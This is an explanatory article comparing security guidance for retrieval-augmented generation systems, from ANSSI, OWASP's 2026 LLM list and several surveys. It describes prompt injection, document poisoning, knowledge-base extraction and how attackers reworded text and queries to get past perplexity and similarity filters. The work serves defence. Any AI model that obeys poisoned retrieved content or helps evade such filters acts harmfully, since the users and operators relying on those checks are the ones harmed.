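| ANSSI, RAG guide | Access to outside sources, and their selection and use | In scope | Not stated in its presentation |
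| OWASP, 2026 list | Access controls on vector stores | Sixth of ten risks | Expert judgment and incident data |
| Ammann and colleagues | Permissions for each user and document | None of 11 risks | Research papers, blog posts and industry reports |
| Nouyep and colleagues | Internal sources reduce four poisoning risks | 1 of 41 risks affects only availability | 43 publications |

According to its presentation, ANSSI's RAG guide covers confidentiality, integrity, availability and the risks of using external sources. In its earlier *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System*, the agency says that it can't guarantee its advice will suit every system, and that administrators should check it first.

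The 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten security risks for LLM applications, dated August 3 (OWASP, 2026), is the first to compare experts' rankings with a large set of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, meaning that an application can do more than it should. Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings are ninth. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* summarises the advice on these weaknesses as access controls and checks on retrieved content.

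Denial of service now carries more weight in the list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, with new emphasis on reasoning models and on attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker. However, incident data show which problems occur, not which defences would have prevented them.

The incidents and the experts' judgments also didn't always agree. Invicti says they fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure, while a security executive quoted by OWASP (2026) says the clearest agreement was on excessive agency. In the same announcement, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, advises developers to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do. This advice applies to the flaws in LangChain's query chain, where a read-only database account is safer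 than an instruction to the model.

Ammann and colleagues' table shows which of 13 measures apply to each of 11 risks, but not how much each measure helps. It lists the same seven measures for all three risks that involve manipulated documents, so a company can't use it to choose among those measures. The researchers also recommend self-hosted models against four risks of exposing data, although Bleeding Llama could expose prompts on self-hosted servers too.

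Nouyep and colleagues list 72 measures, of which 43 prevent attacks, 20 detect them and 9 help a company respond. A system that handles only text, has no knowledge graph or conversation memory and runs on an isolated network avoids 8 of the 41 risks they list. The other 33 remain, although internal sources make four of them less likely.

They leave out unbounded consumption because they regard it as a problem of managing the model's resources, not a threat specific to RAG. *OverThink* is a counterexample because a retrieved document caused the extra reasoning.

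### Which advice researchers have tested

The catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues can include untested measures. They accept five kinds of support, including standards and logical deduction, if it shows that the measure can make an attack less likely or less harmful. Of the 43 publications they cover, 31 mainly concern attacks, 9 concern defences and 3 are frameworks. Many of the measures come from the defence sections of attack papers. Researchers who present a new attack have little reason to tune a defence until it works, and they usually test it only against their own attack.

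The imbalance between attack and defence papers depends on how researchers select them. Xu and colleagues count 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers, but experts chose most of these from 552 eligible papers, so the nearly even ratio partly reflects their choices.

Their more useful finding is that defences and attacks often have different targets. Of the 64 attacks, 31 either target questions the attacker can't know in advance, such as any future question about a product, or try to extract as much of the knowledge base as possible. Only 2 of the 56 defences address such attacks. A filter that performs well on 100 known questions may therefore do much worse against an attacker who wants to block a whole subject.

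Many defences look for unusual text, but newer attacks use fluent sentences that fit the collection. Nouyep and colleagues report that attackers have got past perplexity filters by adapting their texts, and past similarity filters by rewording their queries. Perplexity filters showed the same weakness in the jamming tests.

Success rates measured for text filters hold only for the attacks tested. A parameterised query doesn't need a measured success rate, because developers can check it by reading the code and trying a few difficult values.

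Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, recommend defences at every stage, from filtering questions to checking answers and monitoring the system. They base this on a qualitative comparison of the literature. Whether a second layer adds much depends on what it has in common with the first:

chance of missing an attack = chance that A misses it × chance that B misses it when A has

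If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. But if both look for unusual wording, they may miss the same fluently written attacks, and together still miss close to 10 percent. A company that already has one text filter will probably gain more from a read-only database account or an isolated parser than from another filter.
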